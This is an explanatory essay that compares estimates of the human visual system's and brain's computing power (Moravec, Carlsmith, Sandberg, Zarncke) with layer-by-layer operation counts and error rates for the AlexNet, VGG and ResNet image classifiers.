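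The anatomy of the visual cortex gives some support to Moravec's preference for volume over neuron count. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, a study of chimpanzees, confirms that the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, has more densely packed neurons than other areas. Its neurons are also smaller on average, and smaller neurons tend to have fewer synaptic inputs. An estimate that assigns the same amount of computation to every neuron therefore assigns too much to this area.

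The estimate for the whole visual system depends heavily on the computing power assumed per neuron. The retina estimate implies ten instructions per second for each retinal neuron, while the 1998 brain estimate allows 1,000 for each brain neuron. If the visual cortex has ten billion neurons, it needs 10¹¹ instructions per second at the retinal rate, the same as Moravec's lower figure of 1976, and 10¹³ at the brain rate. By the synapse counts, the average brain neuron has a hundred times as many connections as the average retinal one, which supports the higher rate, but nobody has established that a synapse in the cortex does the same amount of work as one in the retina.

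Carlsmith gave estimates of this kind less weight than others in his report, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He relied more on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's known mechanisms, such as signals crossing synapses. It gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, so Moravec's 10¹⁴ lies near the lower end.

### How much of the brain sees

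An estimate of the computing power of vision based on Moravec's 1998 total for the brain depends on how much of the brain is counted. One estimate, using Moravec's own numbers, multiplies the ten billion visual neurons in *Ripples and Puddles* by 1,000 instructions per second each. The result is 10¹³ instructions per second, a tenth of the brain's total.

Ten billion now looks high for the number of visual neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review of the anatomy, gives an average of 86 billion neurons for the brain and 16 billion for the cerebral cortex, so vision would take up more than 60% of the cortex. The cortical count is uncertain. Three studies in the review found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals in all three varied by 100% or more. Ten billion visual neurons would be nearly the whole cortex at the lowest of those averages, and almost half of it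 even at the highest.

*The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, a study of how neurons are distributed across the cortex, assigns 22.9% of cortical grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies, to a zone of visual areas at the back of the brain. The primary visual cortex is only about 1.5% of the grey matter, so most of the estimated computing power for vision belongs to the areas that come after it. If the visual zone had the same share of the cortex's 16 billion neurons as of its grey matter, it would have 3.7 billion. The true number is probably higher because neurons are packed more densely there. If the zone were twice as dense as the rest of the cortex, it would have about 6 billion. At 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, the estimate is between 4 × 10¹² and 6 × 10¹² instructions per second.

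Moravec scaled by volume, however, which gives a larger estimate. Cortical grey matter fills roughly two-fifths of the brain, so the visual zone takes up about 9% of the brain's volume and is assigned 9 × 10¹². If vision is also assigned a proportional share of the wiring and the rest of the brain, the figure rises to 22.9% of the total, or 2.3 × 10¹³. Scaling by volume gives more than scaling by neuron count because about four of every five neurons are outside the cortex. Most of these are tiny cells in the cerebellum, and they lower the average computing power assigned to each neuron.

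Both calculations omit areas further forward, on the underside of the temporal lobe, that help people recognise objects. The 22.9% covers only the zone at the back. Including these areas would raise the estimated computing power, though probably by less than a factor of two, so the size of the visual cortex is a minor source of uncertainty. Moravec's figure of ten billion neurons was too high, but his estimate of 10¹³ falls within the range that the later measurements give when combined with his 1998 figures for the computing power of a given amount of tissue. The doubts that could change his estimate by a factor of ten or more concern those 1998 figures.

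The table's visual column gives an assumed tenth of each estimate that covers only the whole brain, and 22.9% of Sandberg's estimate, which covers the cortex.

| Estimate | Whole brain, operations per second | Visual system, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976, every operation on every point | none in these units | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1976, after his sixteenfold cut | none in these units | 10¹¹ |
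| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1998, with his ten billion visual neurons | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ |
| The same, with measured neuron counts | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹² to 6 × 10¹² |
| The same, with measured volumes of visual cortex | 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹² to 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| The 1998 method, with a retina that lines half the eyeball | 3 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Sandberg, 1998, from spikes between columns | 10¹⁶ (cortex only) | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
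| Carlsmith, 2020, mechanistic method | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹² to 10¹⁶ |

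## How much computing AlexNet, VGG and ResNet do per image

Estimates of the human visual system's computing power range from 10¹¹ to about 10¹⁶ operations per second. The classifiers' computation is known much more precisely. The papers that introduced AlexNet, VGG and ResNet describe every layer, so multiplying out the layer sizes gives a nearly exact count of operations for one pass over one image. Matching those counts to error rates is harder, because the error rates that made the networks famous came from many passes over each image.

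### One layer of AlexNet by hand

The formula used earlier for ResNet's first layer gives F × F × M × N × K × K multiply-adds for a convolutional layer. M is the number of grids each filter reads, N is the number of filters and K is the filter width. *Selective Deep Convolutional Neural Network for Low Cost Distorted Image Classification* (2018) gives M × N × K × K as the layer's number of weights. A layer's multiply-adds are therefore its number of weights times the F × F positions at which the program applies them, so a layer with few weights can still need many multiply-adds if it runs over a large grid.

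Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a first layer of 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide and 11 high, which read the three colour grids of the photograph. The program moves each filter four pixels at a time, so the output grid is only 55 positions wide. The count goes as follows:

- One filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights.
- It visits 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions, which takes 363 × 3,025 = 1,098,075 multiply-adds.
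- The 96 filters together take 105,415,200.

That is about 211 million FLOPs, the figure that *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) gives for the layer. It also lists 12 million FLOPs for a step that evens out the layer's outputs and 0.3 million for pooling, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest number in each small patch. Leaving such steps out changes the total little.

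The sizes given in the AlexNet paper are slightly inconsistent. A grid 55 positions wide needs an input 227 pixels wide, but the paper gives 224. It also lists 253,440 neurons for the first layer, but 55 × 55 × 96 is 290,400. The larger number agrees better with the paper's total of 650,000 neurons, and using the smaller one would lower the network's multiply-adds by less than 2%.

The same formula gives the other layers:

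| AlexNet layer | Filters | Grids each filter reads | Output grid | Weights | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96, 11 × 11 | 3 | 55 × 55 | 0.03 million | 105.4 million |
| 2 | 256, 5 × 5 | 48 | 27 × 27 | 0.3 million | 223.9 million |
| 3 | 384, 3 × 3 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 0.9 million | 149.5 million |
| 4 | 384, 3 × 3 | 192 | 13 × 13 | 0.7 million | 112.1 million |
| 5 | 256, 3 × 3 | 192 | 13 × 13 | 0.4 million | 74.8 million |
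| 6 to 8 | fully connected | | | 58.6 million | 58.6 million |
| Total | | | | 61 million | 724 million |

*The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of deep learning, also gives 724 million. Some other counts are higher, such as the 1.07 billion that *MPNA* (2018), a paper on chip design, gives for the five convolutional layers alone. The formula gives that number if every filter reads all the grids of the previous layer, but in the real network the filters of layers 2, 4 and 5 read only half of them. Krizhevsky and his co-authors trained the network on graphics cards with three gigabytes of memory each, so they split it across two cards that exchanged results only at certain layers.

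The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that every output has its own weight for every input. The program uses each weight only once per image, so a layer's multiply-adds equal its inputs times its outputs, as *Accuracy is not the only Metric that matters* explains. These three layers hold 96% of AlexNet's weights but do 8% of its arithmetic. The number of weights, which people often quote as the size of a network, is therefore a poor guide to its inference compute.

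Krizhevsky and colleagues chose this size because the cards had limited memory and training already took five to six days. They expected larger networks to do better, and wrote that theirs was still many orders of magnitude short of the infero-temporal pathway, the part of the human visual system that recognises objects.

### VGG and the price of small steps

In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested how much depth alone improves a classifier. They kept the design as uniform as they could and added layers. Every filter in their 16-layer network, VGG-16, is three positions wide.

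Three layers of 3 × 3 filters in a row respond to a patch seven positions wide, as one layer of 7 × 7 filters would, but they use fewer weights. If each layer takes in C grids and puts out C, the three layers have 3 × 9C² = 27C² weights and the single layer has 49C². The stack also applies the rectifier three times instead of once, which allows it to compute more complicated functions.

The network still needs a great deal of computing, because its filters move one pixel at a time. On a 224-pixel image that makes 50,176 positions, nearly 17 times as many as in AlexNet's first layer. *PASCAL* (2025) lists 87 million multiply-adds for the first layer and 1.85 billion for the second, whose 64 filters each read 64 grids. The second layer alone needs two and a half times as many as all of AlexNet.

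Pooling halves the width of the grid several times, but the later layers don't need much less computing, because Simonyan and Zisserman doubled the number of filters at each halving except at the end. Each doubling gives a full layer four times as many weights to apply at a quarter as many positions, so it still takes 1.85 billion multiply-adds. The 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers together take 15,470,264,320 multiply-adds, or about 31 billion FLOPs. The ResNet paper's figure of 15.3 billion multiply-adds leaves out the fully connected layers, which contribute only 0.12 billion even though they hold 124 million of the network's 138 million weights.

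The deeper VGG networks were more accurate. VGG-11, the shallowest in the series, takes about 7.6 billion multiply-adds per image, and VGG-16 takes about twice as many. With the shorter side of the photograph resized to 256 pixels, VGG-11 had a top-5 error of 10.4% and VGG-16 had 8.8%, a reduction of about one-sixth.

### Why 152 layers cost less than 16

By 2015 researchers had found that adding more layers to a network like VGG eventually made it less accurate. Kaiming He and colleagues trained two such plain networks and got a top-1 error of 27.9% with 18 layers and 28.5% with 34. The deeper network also did worse on the images it had trained on, so overfitting didn't explain the difference. This was odd, since the extra layers could in principle pass their input through unchanged, which would make the deeper network as accurate as the shallower one.

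Their remedy was to make copying the default. In a residual network, the program adds the input x of each small block of layers to the block's output, so the block computes

y = F(x) + x

and its layers only have to learn F, the change to make. If no change is useful, training can push F towards zero. With these shortcuts the 34-layer network had an error of 25.0% and the 18-layer one 27.9%. A shortcut usually costs one addition per number, which is negligible next to the convolutions.

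Shortcut connections made deep networks workable, but ResNet needs relatively little computation because of two other design choices. One is to shrink the image early. The first layer moves two pixels at a time and pooling follows immediately, so the second layer works on a grid only 56 positions wide. These first steps take 118 million multiply-adds. VGG-16 has four layers working on grids 224 and 112 positions wide, and they take 4.7 billion multiply-adds, almost a third of its total.

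The other is what He and colleagues call a bottleneck, which they adopted because they were worried about training time. Suppose a block receives 256 grids, each 56 positions wide. It handles them in three steps:

- A layer of 64 filters, each one position wide, condenses the 256 grids into 64. This takes 51 million multiply-adds.
- A layer of 64 filters, each three positions wide, looks for patterns in those 64 grids, for 116 million.
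- A layer of 256 filters, one position wide, expands the result back to 256 grids, for another 51 million.

The block takes 218 million multiply-adds. A single VGG layer with 256 grids in and out, each of the same width as the block's, takes 1.85 billion, eight and a half times as many, because its three-wide filters read all 256 grids. ResNet-152 has 50 of these blocks, and nearly all of them take 218 million, because the network also doubles the number of filters whenever it halves the grid's width. Its 152 layers together take 11.3 billion multiply-adds, about as many as six such VGG layers.

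ResNet also drops the large fully connected layers. It averages each of the last 2,048 grids to one number and passes those numbers through a single layer of two million weights. This removes a great many weights but hardly reduces the computation. Going by its layer sizes, ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights, nearly the same as AlexNet, but does 16 times as much arithmetic.

### The error rates came from many passes

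These counts are for one network processing one crop of a photograph once, so an error rate given with them has to be measured the same way. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares networks on that basis for this reason, but the original papers mostly don't.

Krizhevsky and colleagues took five crops of each test image, from the corners and the centre, added a mirror image of each, and averaged the ten results. A footnote gives the error with a single crop as 18.3% on the 2010 test images, compared with 17.0% for ten crops. On the 2012 contest images, which were evidently harder, one network with ten crops had an error of 18.2%. The winning entry combined seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 22,000 ImageNet categories, and had an error of 15.3%.

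The VGG and ResNet papers don't give single-crop top-5 errors for VGG-16 or ResNet-152, so they have to be estimated. Using ten crops instead of one lowered AlexNet's error by 1.3 percentage points, which removed 7% of its mistakes. If the other networks gained about as much, either in percentage points or as a share of their mistakes, the single-crop errors would be 10% to 11% for VGG-16 and 6% to 7% for ResNet-152.

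The table below gives the published top-5 errors. The errors in the ensemble column were measured on the contest's withheld test images, and those in the other columns on its 50,000 validation images. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that results on the two sets differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

| Network | Ten crops | Several sizes, one network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 18.2% | none published | 15.3% (7 networks) |
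| VGG-16 | 9.33% | 7.5% | 7.3% (7 networks, some of other depths) |
| Rectifier network, largest version | 7.38% | 5.71% | 4.94% (6 networks, five of them smaller) |
| ResNet-152 | 5.71% | 4.49% | 3.57% (6 networks, two of them ResNet-152) |

The rectifier network is a separate design by the same Microsoft group, from earlier in 2015. Its 4.94% error was the first below the 5.1% that the contest's organisers had recorded for a person.

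Classifying ten crops takes ten passes, or 7.2 billion multiply-adds for AlexNet, 155 billion for VGG-16 and 113 billion for ResNet-152. Because the crops overlap, the program repeats much of the arithmetic. Simonyan and Zisserman instead ran the convolutional layers once over the whole resized photograph and once over its mirror image, and averaged the scores across positions. For VGG-16, with the photograph's shorter side resized to 384 pixels, this takes about 91 billion multiply-adds and gives an error of 8.1%, fewer multiply-adds and a lower error than with ten crops.

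The same paper contains an extreme example of using more computation to improve accuracy. Two of the networks together, tested on whole photographs at three sizes, had an error of 7.0% and used about 0.7 trillion multiply-adds per image. Adding 150 separate crops per network reduced the error to 6.8% but increased the computation to about 5.9 trillion multiply-adds. Simonyan and Zisserman thought that using so many crops was not worth the extra time in practice.

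### What ResNet's best results cost

The totals in the rest of this section are estimates, since none of these papers gives an operation count for its full test procedure. They are based on the rule that the number of operations in a convolutional layer grows with the area of the image.

For its best results, He and colleagues ran ResNet over the whole photograph at five sizes, with shorter sides of 224, 256, 384, 480 and 640 pixels, and averaged the scores. Treating the photographs as square, the cost relative to one 224-pixel pass is

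(224² + 256² + 384² + 480² + 640²) / 224² = 903,168 / 50,176 = 18.0

The largest image size alone accounts for more than eight of the 18 passes. At 11.3 billion multiply-adds per pass, a single ResNet-152 uses about 203 billion to reach its 4.49% error.

This figure could be too low for two reasons. The earlier papers whose procedure He and colleagues followed also ran a mirrored copy of each image, so they probably did the same, which would double the total to about 407 billion. Photographs are also usually not square. One with sides in a ratio of four to three has a third more area than a square with the same shorter side, so testing on the whole image takes a third more computation.

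The contest entry with the 3.57% error averaged the outputs of six networks of different depths, only two of which had 152 layers. The paper doesn't give the depths of the other four. If they all had 34 layers, at 3.6 billion multiply-adds each, one pass through the ensemble takes 37 billion. If they all had 101 layers, at 7.6 billion each, it takes 53 billion. Running the ensemble on a photograph at five sizes takes 0.7 to 1.0 trillion multiply-adds, or 1.3 to 1.9 trillion with mirrored copies. Pairing the 3.57% error with the 11.3 billion figure therefore understates the computation by a factor of at least 60, and probably more than 100.

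### The network behind the 4.94%

The rectifier network is named for a change to the step between layers. An ordinary rectifier sets negative values to zero. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) instead multiplied them by a small number that the network learned during training. This added almost no computation and reduced the error of their 19-layer model from 6.51% to 6.28%.

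"Delving Deep into Rectifiers" describes three networks, A, B and C, that take 19.0, 23.2 and 53.0 billion operations per pass. These must be multiply-adds, since the paper lists VGG-19 at 19.6 billion on the same scale. Making the network wider reduced the error more than making it deeper. C has the same 22 layers as B but more filters in most of them, and its error was 5.71%, compared with 6.27% for B.

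In the paper, model A had errors of 8.08%, 7.03% and 7.39% on images with shorter sides of 256, 384 and 480 pixels, so the middle size was best. Averaging the results from all three sizes lowered the error to 6.28%, but took 8.8 times as much computing as a single 224-pixel pass and three times as much as the 384-pixel size alone.

If the group tested version C in the same way, reaching its 5.71% error took about 470 billion multiply-adds per photograph, or 940 billion with the mirrored copies the paper reports using. ResNet-152 reached the same error with ten crops and 113 billion multiply-adds, about an eighth of the 940 billion.

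Six networks produced the 4.94% error rate. One was version C, at least three were A or B, and the paper describes the others only as much less accurate than C. Assuming that those others need about as much computing as A or B, one pass through all six takes 150 to 160 billion multiply-adds. Running them on the photograph at three sizes brings the total to about 1.4 trillion, and adding mirrored copies brings it to about 2.8 trillion. The true figure is higher, perhaps by a third, because the fully connected layers run again at every window position, so their computing grows faster than the photograph's area.

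The first ensemble to beat the human score therefore probably did more arithmetic per image than the more accurate ResNet entry later in the year. A single ResNet-101, tested at five sizes, also beat the human score, with an error of 4.60% and much less computation. At 7.6 billion multiply-adds a pass, testing it this way takes about 140 billion per image, or 270 billion with mirrored copies. It needs the least computation of the set-ups here with an error below 5.1%. No network here had an error that low with one crop or with ten.

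The last table gives both forms of each result. The contest totals are all estimates that include mirrored copies and assume square photographs. The 4.94% result came from the contest's test server, but outside the yearly competition.

| Network and test | Top-5 error | Multiply-adds per image | FLOPs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, one crop | 18.3% (2010 images) | 0.72 billion | 1.4 billion |
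| AlexNet, seven networks, ten crops | 15.3% | 50 billion | 100 billion |
| VGG-16, one crop | 10% to 11% (estimate) | 15.5 billion | 31 billion |
| VGG, seven networks, three sizes each | 7.3% | 1.5 trillion | 3 trillion |
| Rectifier network C, one crop | 8% to 9% (estimate) | 53 billion | 106 billion |
| Rectifier networks, six, three sizes | 4.94% | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 trillion |
| ResNet-152, one crop | 6% to 7% (estimate) | 11.3 billion | 22.6 billion |
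| ResNet, six networks, five sizes | 3.57% | 1.3 to 1.9 trillion | 2.7 to 3.8 trillion |

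## The classifiers' computing set against the brain estimates

Comparing the classifiers' operation counts with Moravec's figures requires converting units, frame rate and resolution, and none of these conversions has a single right value.

### Three exchange rates

The tables below count one instruction as one FLOP, so a multiply-add counts as two instructions. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) uses the same convention for networks, counting two FLOPs for each multiply-add in a layer and none for the rectifier. The actual number of instructions per multiply-add varies about a hundredfold, from one sixteenth to six, depending on the program and the processor.

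Operation counts do predict how long a given machine takes. *An Analysis of Deep Neural Network Models for Practical Applications* (2016) timed several networks on an NVIDIA TX1, a small computer module, and found that the time per image rose almost linearly with the number of operations. One exception was AlexNet, which ran about three times faster per image when the module processed 64 images together than one at a time, although the arithmetic per image was the same.

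Converting computation per image into computation per second requires an image rate. Moravec assumed ten images a second, and the neuroscientist Won Mok Shim told Joseph Carlsmith that researchers broadly agree on about that rate for recognition. Recordings from monkeys also fit it. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex for Core Visual Object Recognition* (2014) reports that the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition, responds 70 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appears, and compares this with a network that took 65 milliseconds per image on a graphics card. But the network's time is an average from processing 128 images together in 8.4 seconds, so the wait for any one answer may have been much longer.

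The last conversion is for resolution. A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, about a twentieth of the retina's million points, so running a classifier on a million points would take about 20 times as much computing. Each pixel has three colour values, so one could also compare 150,528 numbers with a million fibres, which gives a factor of about seven.

Whether to apply that factor depends on the task. A photograph on a screen fills only part of a person's visual field, so only some of the million fibres carry it. An image of 50,000 pixels may be enough to name what is in the photograph. A machine that has to watch the whole scene needs the larger image, though not one that is equally sharp everywhere, since people see sharply and in colour only near the centre of their gaze.

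### One picture against one second of the retina

The table compares the computing needed to classify one image with the retina estimate of 10⁹ instructions per second. The single-crop errors come from *Accelerating CNN inference on FPGAs* (Abdelouahab, Pelcat and colleagues, 2018), a survey of chips for running convolutional networks. The survey also covers two useful comparisons, Google's 2014 network GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, a shallower relative of ResNet-152.

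| Network and test | Top-5 error | FLOPs per image | Seconds of the retina estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, one crop | 19.8% | 1.4 billion | 1.4 |
| GoogLeNet, one crop | 10.1% | 3.2 billion | 3.2 |
| ResNet-50, one crop | 7.8% | 7.7 billion | 7.7 |
| ResNet-152, one crop | 6.7% | 22.6 billion | 23 |
| VGG-16, one crop | 9.9% | 31 billion | 31 |
| ResNet contest entry | 3.57% | 2.7 to 3.8 trillion | 2,700 to 3,800 |

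AlexNet's 0.72 billion multiply-adds, or 1.4 billion FLOPs, are close to Moravec's estimate for one second of the retina's processing. This match doesn't by itself show that Moravec predicted the computing power machine vision would need.

The match is misleading because it compares one small image with ten large ones. The retina estimate comes to 100 million instructions per large image. AlexNet does 14 times as much computation on its one image, which has a twentieth as many pixels, so its computation per pixel is about 290 times the retina estimate's figure.

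The two systems also do different jobs, since AlexNet names objects, which the retina cannot recognise. A program that did only the retina's job should need much less computing than AlexNet, and Moravec's estimate is much smaller per pixel.

AlexNet's first layer makes a fairer comparison with the retina. Carlsmith notes that the early layers of image classifiers contain edge detectors similar to those neuroscientists use to model the first visual area of the cortex. AlexNet's first layer produces 290,400 outputs, and each takes 363 multiply-adds, or 726 FLOPs. That is about seven times the 100 instructions Moravec allowed per detection in 1998, and two or three times his later figure. Part of the gap arises because the layer's filters cover much larger patches than Moravec's edge detectors did. The layer also makes nearly six detections per pixel, compared with the retina's one fibre per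 point. To process a million points ten times a second, the layer would need about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 40 times the retina estimate.

### Ten pictures a second against the visual-system budgets

The next table uses the earlier estimates of the visual system's computing power, some of which assume that vision takes a tenth of the brain's computing. *Natural Language Processing* (1996), a paper on the complexity of language, offers some support for that share. It attributes to Moravec figures of 1 million MIPS for the human visual system, 10 million MIPS for the human brain and 100,000 MIPS for a monkey's visual system.

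The table also includes Carlsmith's central figure for the whole brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which he thought was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts this figure instead of making a new estimate. A tenth of Carlsmith's figure is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Each column heading gives a classifier's FLOP/s at ten images a second, and each entry is that number divided by the budget. The table includes ResNet-101 at five sizes because it needed the least computation of the set-ups that beat the recorded human score.

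| Visual-system budget | Operations per second | AlexNet, one crop (1.4 × 10¹⁰) | ResNet-152, one crop (2.3 × 10¹¹) | ResNet-101, five sizes (5.4 × 10¹²) | ResNet contest entry (3 × 10¹³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976, after his cut | 10¹¹ | 1/7 | 2.3 | 54 | 300 |
| 1998 method, retina lining half the eyeball | 3 × 10¹¹ | 1/20 | 3/4 | 18 | 100 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹² | 1/70 | 1/4 | 5 | 30 |
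| Moravec, 1976, before his cut | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1/110 | 1/7 | 3.4 | 19 |
| Moravec, 1998, ten billion visual neurons | 10¹³ | 1/700 | 1/44 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁴ | 1/7,000 | 1/440 | 1/19 | 1/3 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1/140,000 | 1/9,000 | 1/370 | 1/70 |
| Carlsmith, top of his range | 10¹⁶ | 1/700,000 | 1/44,000 | 1/1,900 | 1/330 |

ResNet-101, which beat the human score in 2015, used about half the computing that Moravec's 1998 method assigns to human vision. Using later measurements of the visual cortex would raise or lower that ratio by a factor of about two and a half, which is still close agreement for a forecast of this kind.

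The agreement depends on requiring the network to beat the human score. ResNet-152 with a single crop has an error of 6.7%, only 2.1 percentage points worse than ResNet-101 at five sizes, and uses 1/24 of the computing. If 6.7% is close enough to human performance, the classifier uses 1/44 of the computing allowed by the 1998 estimate. The contest entry has an error one percentage point lower than ResNet-101 at five sizes and uses three times the computing the estimate allows.

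Machines with this much computing power could also be built. The TX1 module took a fifth of a second to process one VGG image. At about 31 billion FLOPs per image, that is roughly 1.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, more than Moravec's lowest 1976 estimate for all of human vision.

### Work per pixel

Dividing the computing by the number of pixels and images corrects for differences in picture size and frame rate. The 1976 estimate comes to 160,000 instructions per point per image, or 10,000 after Moravec's sixteenfold cut. The 1998 budget of 10¹³ comes to a million per point per image.

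| Network, one crop | Multiply-adds per pixel | FLOPs per pixel | Divided by 160,000 (1976) | Divided by 10,000 (1976, after the cut) | Divided by 1,000,000 (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 14,000 | 29,000 | 0.18 | 2.9 | 0.03 |
| GoogLeNet | 31,000 | 63,000 | 0.39 | 6.3 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 77,000 | 154,000 | 0.96 | 15 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-152 | 225,000 | 450,000 | 2.8 | 45 | 0.45 |
| VGG-16 | 308,000 | 617,000 | 3.9 | 62 | 0.62 |

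Every network in the table is within a factor of six of the uncut 1976 estimate, and ResNet-50 is within 4%. The agreement is closer than in the per-second table, where a classifier that processes a smaller picture appears to need less computing.

The match to within 4% is a coincidence, since Moravec's figure rests on a guess about the depth of the cortex and has nothing to do with how ResNet-50 works. The match also depends on how multiply-adds are converted to instructions. At six instructions per multiply-add, ResNet-50 needs nearly three times the 1976 estimate, and at sixteen multiply-adds per instruction it needs a thirty-third of it.

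GoogLeNet also shows that work per pixel doesn't measure how hard the task is, because it makes almost exactly as many errors as VGG-16 with a tenth of the work.

### What a match can prove

Each choice moves the ratio between classifier and brain by a different amount:

- Counting six instructions per multiply-add, or a sixteenth of one, changes it about a hundredfold.
- Running the classifier a hundred times a second, to match Markus Meister's estimate for the retina, instead of ten times changes it tenfold.
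- Enlarging the picture to a million points changes it twentyfold.
- Replacing AlexNet with VGG-16 changes it twentyfold.
- Replacing one crop through ResNet-152 with the ResNet contest entry changes it more than a hundredfold.
- Moving from the lowest visual-system budget to the highest changes it a hundred thousandfold.

The entries in the per-second table alone run from 300 down to 1/700,000, so some classifier was almost bound to match some budget, whether or not Moravec's method was sound. A match would have been stronger evidence if somebody had chosen the network, the test procedure and the budget beforehand.

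The comparison is also limited because a classifier's operation count is only an upper bound on the computing that classification needs, and classification is only one of the things people do with their eyes. If a classifier uses less than the budget, the rest of vision might use the remainder, but the true budget could also be much smaller. If a classifier uses more, the budget could still be right, because a more efficient network may exist, just as GoogLeNet is more efficient than VGG-16.

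A classifier needs at most about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s to score below the recorded human error on ImageNet at ten images a second, so this task alone does not require 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This bears on the estimate for vision as a whole only to the extent that naming objects is a large part of what the visual system does.

### Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex

Researchers can use a classifier to produce a brain estimate as well as to check one. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) treats an image classifier as a program that already performs part of the visual cortex's work. This applies Moravec's functional method to the visual cortex instead of the retina.

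The calculation starts with EfficientNet-B2, a later network designed to need little arithmetic. It gets about 95% of ImageNet images right within five guesses and takes about 10⁹ FLOPs per image, which is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. The whole-brain figure is then

10¹⁰ × k / s

where s is the share of the brain's capacity that goes into tasks like image classification while a person performs them, and k is how much more computing the network would need to match people fully at that task.

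To estimate s, Carlsmith first estimated that the primary visual cortex contains 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons and the whole visual cortex 1% to 10%. He then guessed that classification uses between 1% of the primary visual cortex's capacity and 10% of the whole visual cortex's. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had suggested focusing on the primary visual cortex, which he considered a conservative choice.

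A little evidence supports these guesses. In one set of recordings from monkeys, the image shown explained about 28% of the variation in firing for roughly half of the neurons. Networks trained on object recognition could predict about half of that 28%. Multiplying ½ × 28% × ½ gives 7% as the share of activity in the primary visual cortex that the networks could predict. Carlsmith offered this as a loose attempt and didn't explore it further.

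He used three values for k. A factor of 10 allows for the difference between 150,000 input numbers and a million optic nerve fibres. A factor of 100 roughly matches the extra computing used by BiT-L, a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. The factor of 1,000 includes another factor of 10 for further improvements, and he wrote that he had basically "pulled this number out of thin air".

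| Case | Share of visual cortex used | Share of the whole brain, s | Extra computing, k | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Moravec's 10¹⁴ is at the top of the low case. For the formula to give his figure, classification would have to use 0.1% of the brain if k is 10 and 1% if k is 100, both of which are possible. If k is 1,000, it would have to use 10%, the highest estimate for the entire visual cortex. Moravec's total is therefore hard to reconcile with this method if fully matching people takes a thousand times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2.

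Two considerations might lower Carlsmith's numbers. Many of a network's multiplications are by zero (50% to 98%, according to the chip company Cerebras), and Amodei pointed out that skipping these would reduce the count. Researchers might also shrink the network further without losing much accuracy. But finding and outlining every object in a picture takes far more arithmetic than naming one. EfficientDet-D7, a network for that task, uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per image, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2.

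Carlsmith's deeper doubt is whether s means anything. He illustrates it by asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question has no sensible answer, so even "more than a millionth" would be a mistake. The visual cortex learns, predicts and responds to an animal's own movements, and no patch of it is devoted only to classification. If s is like the wheelbarrow fraction, even a cautious-looking range of guesses could be meaningless.

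He did think vision was a fairer subject for such a comparison than arithmetic. A person multiplying two large numbers uses an enormous number of neural signals to do what a computer does in one operation, because the brain evolved to spot food and predators, not to multiply.

He concluded that a whole-brain figure well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 does about a thousandth of the computing needed to match about 1% of the primary visual cortex. He found this mildly reassuring about his main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but gave the calculation less weight than the rest of his report.

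### Zarncke's estimate

Gunnar Zarncke made a simpler calculation in *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He assumed that a leading image classifier does the whole job of the primary visual cortex, and scaled up by the number of neurons. The classifier was CoAtNet-7, which has 2.5 billion weights and takes 2.6 × 10¹² FLOPs per image. With 280 million neurons in the primary visual cortex and 86 billion in the brain, the sum is

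2.6 × 10¹² FLOPs × 10 images per second × (86 billion / 280 million) = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

for the whole brain, or 80 times Moravec's 1998 total.

Most of the difference comes from the choice of classifier. The same calculation gives 7 × 10¹³ with ResNet-152 and a single crop, close to Moravec's 10¹⁴, and 3 × 10¹² with EfficientNet-B2. The choice of brain region also matters. Zarncke used only the primary visual cortex to leave out mental processes that classifiers clearly don't perform, but a smaller region means a larger multiplier. With a visual cortex of 4 to 6 billion neurons, CoAtNet-7 would imply roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10¹⁴ for the brain.

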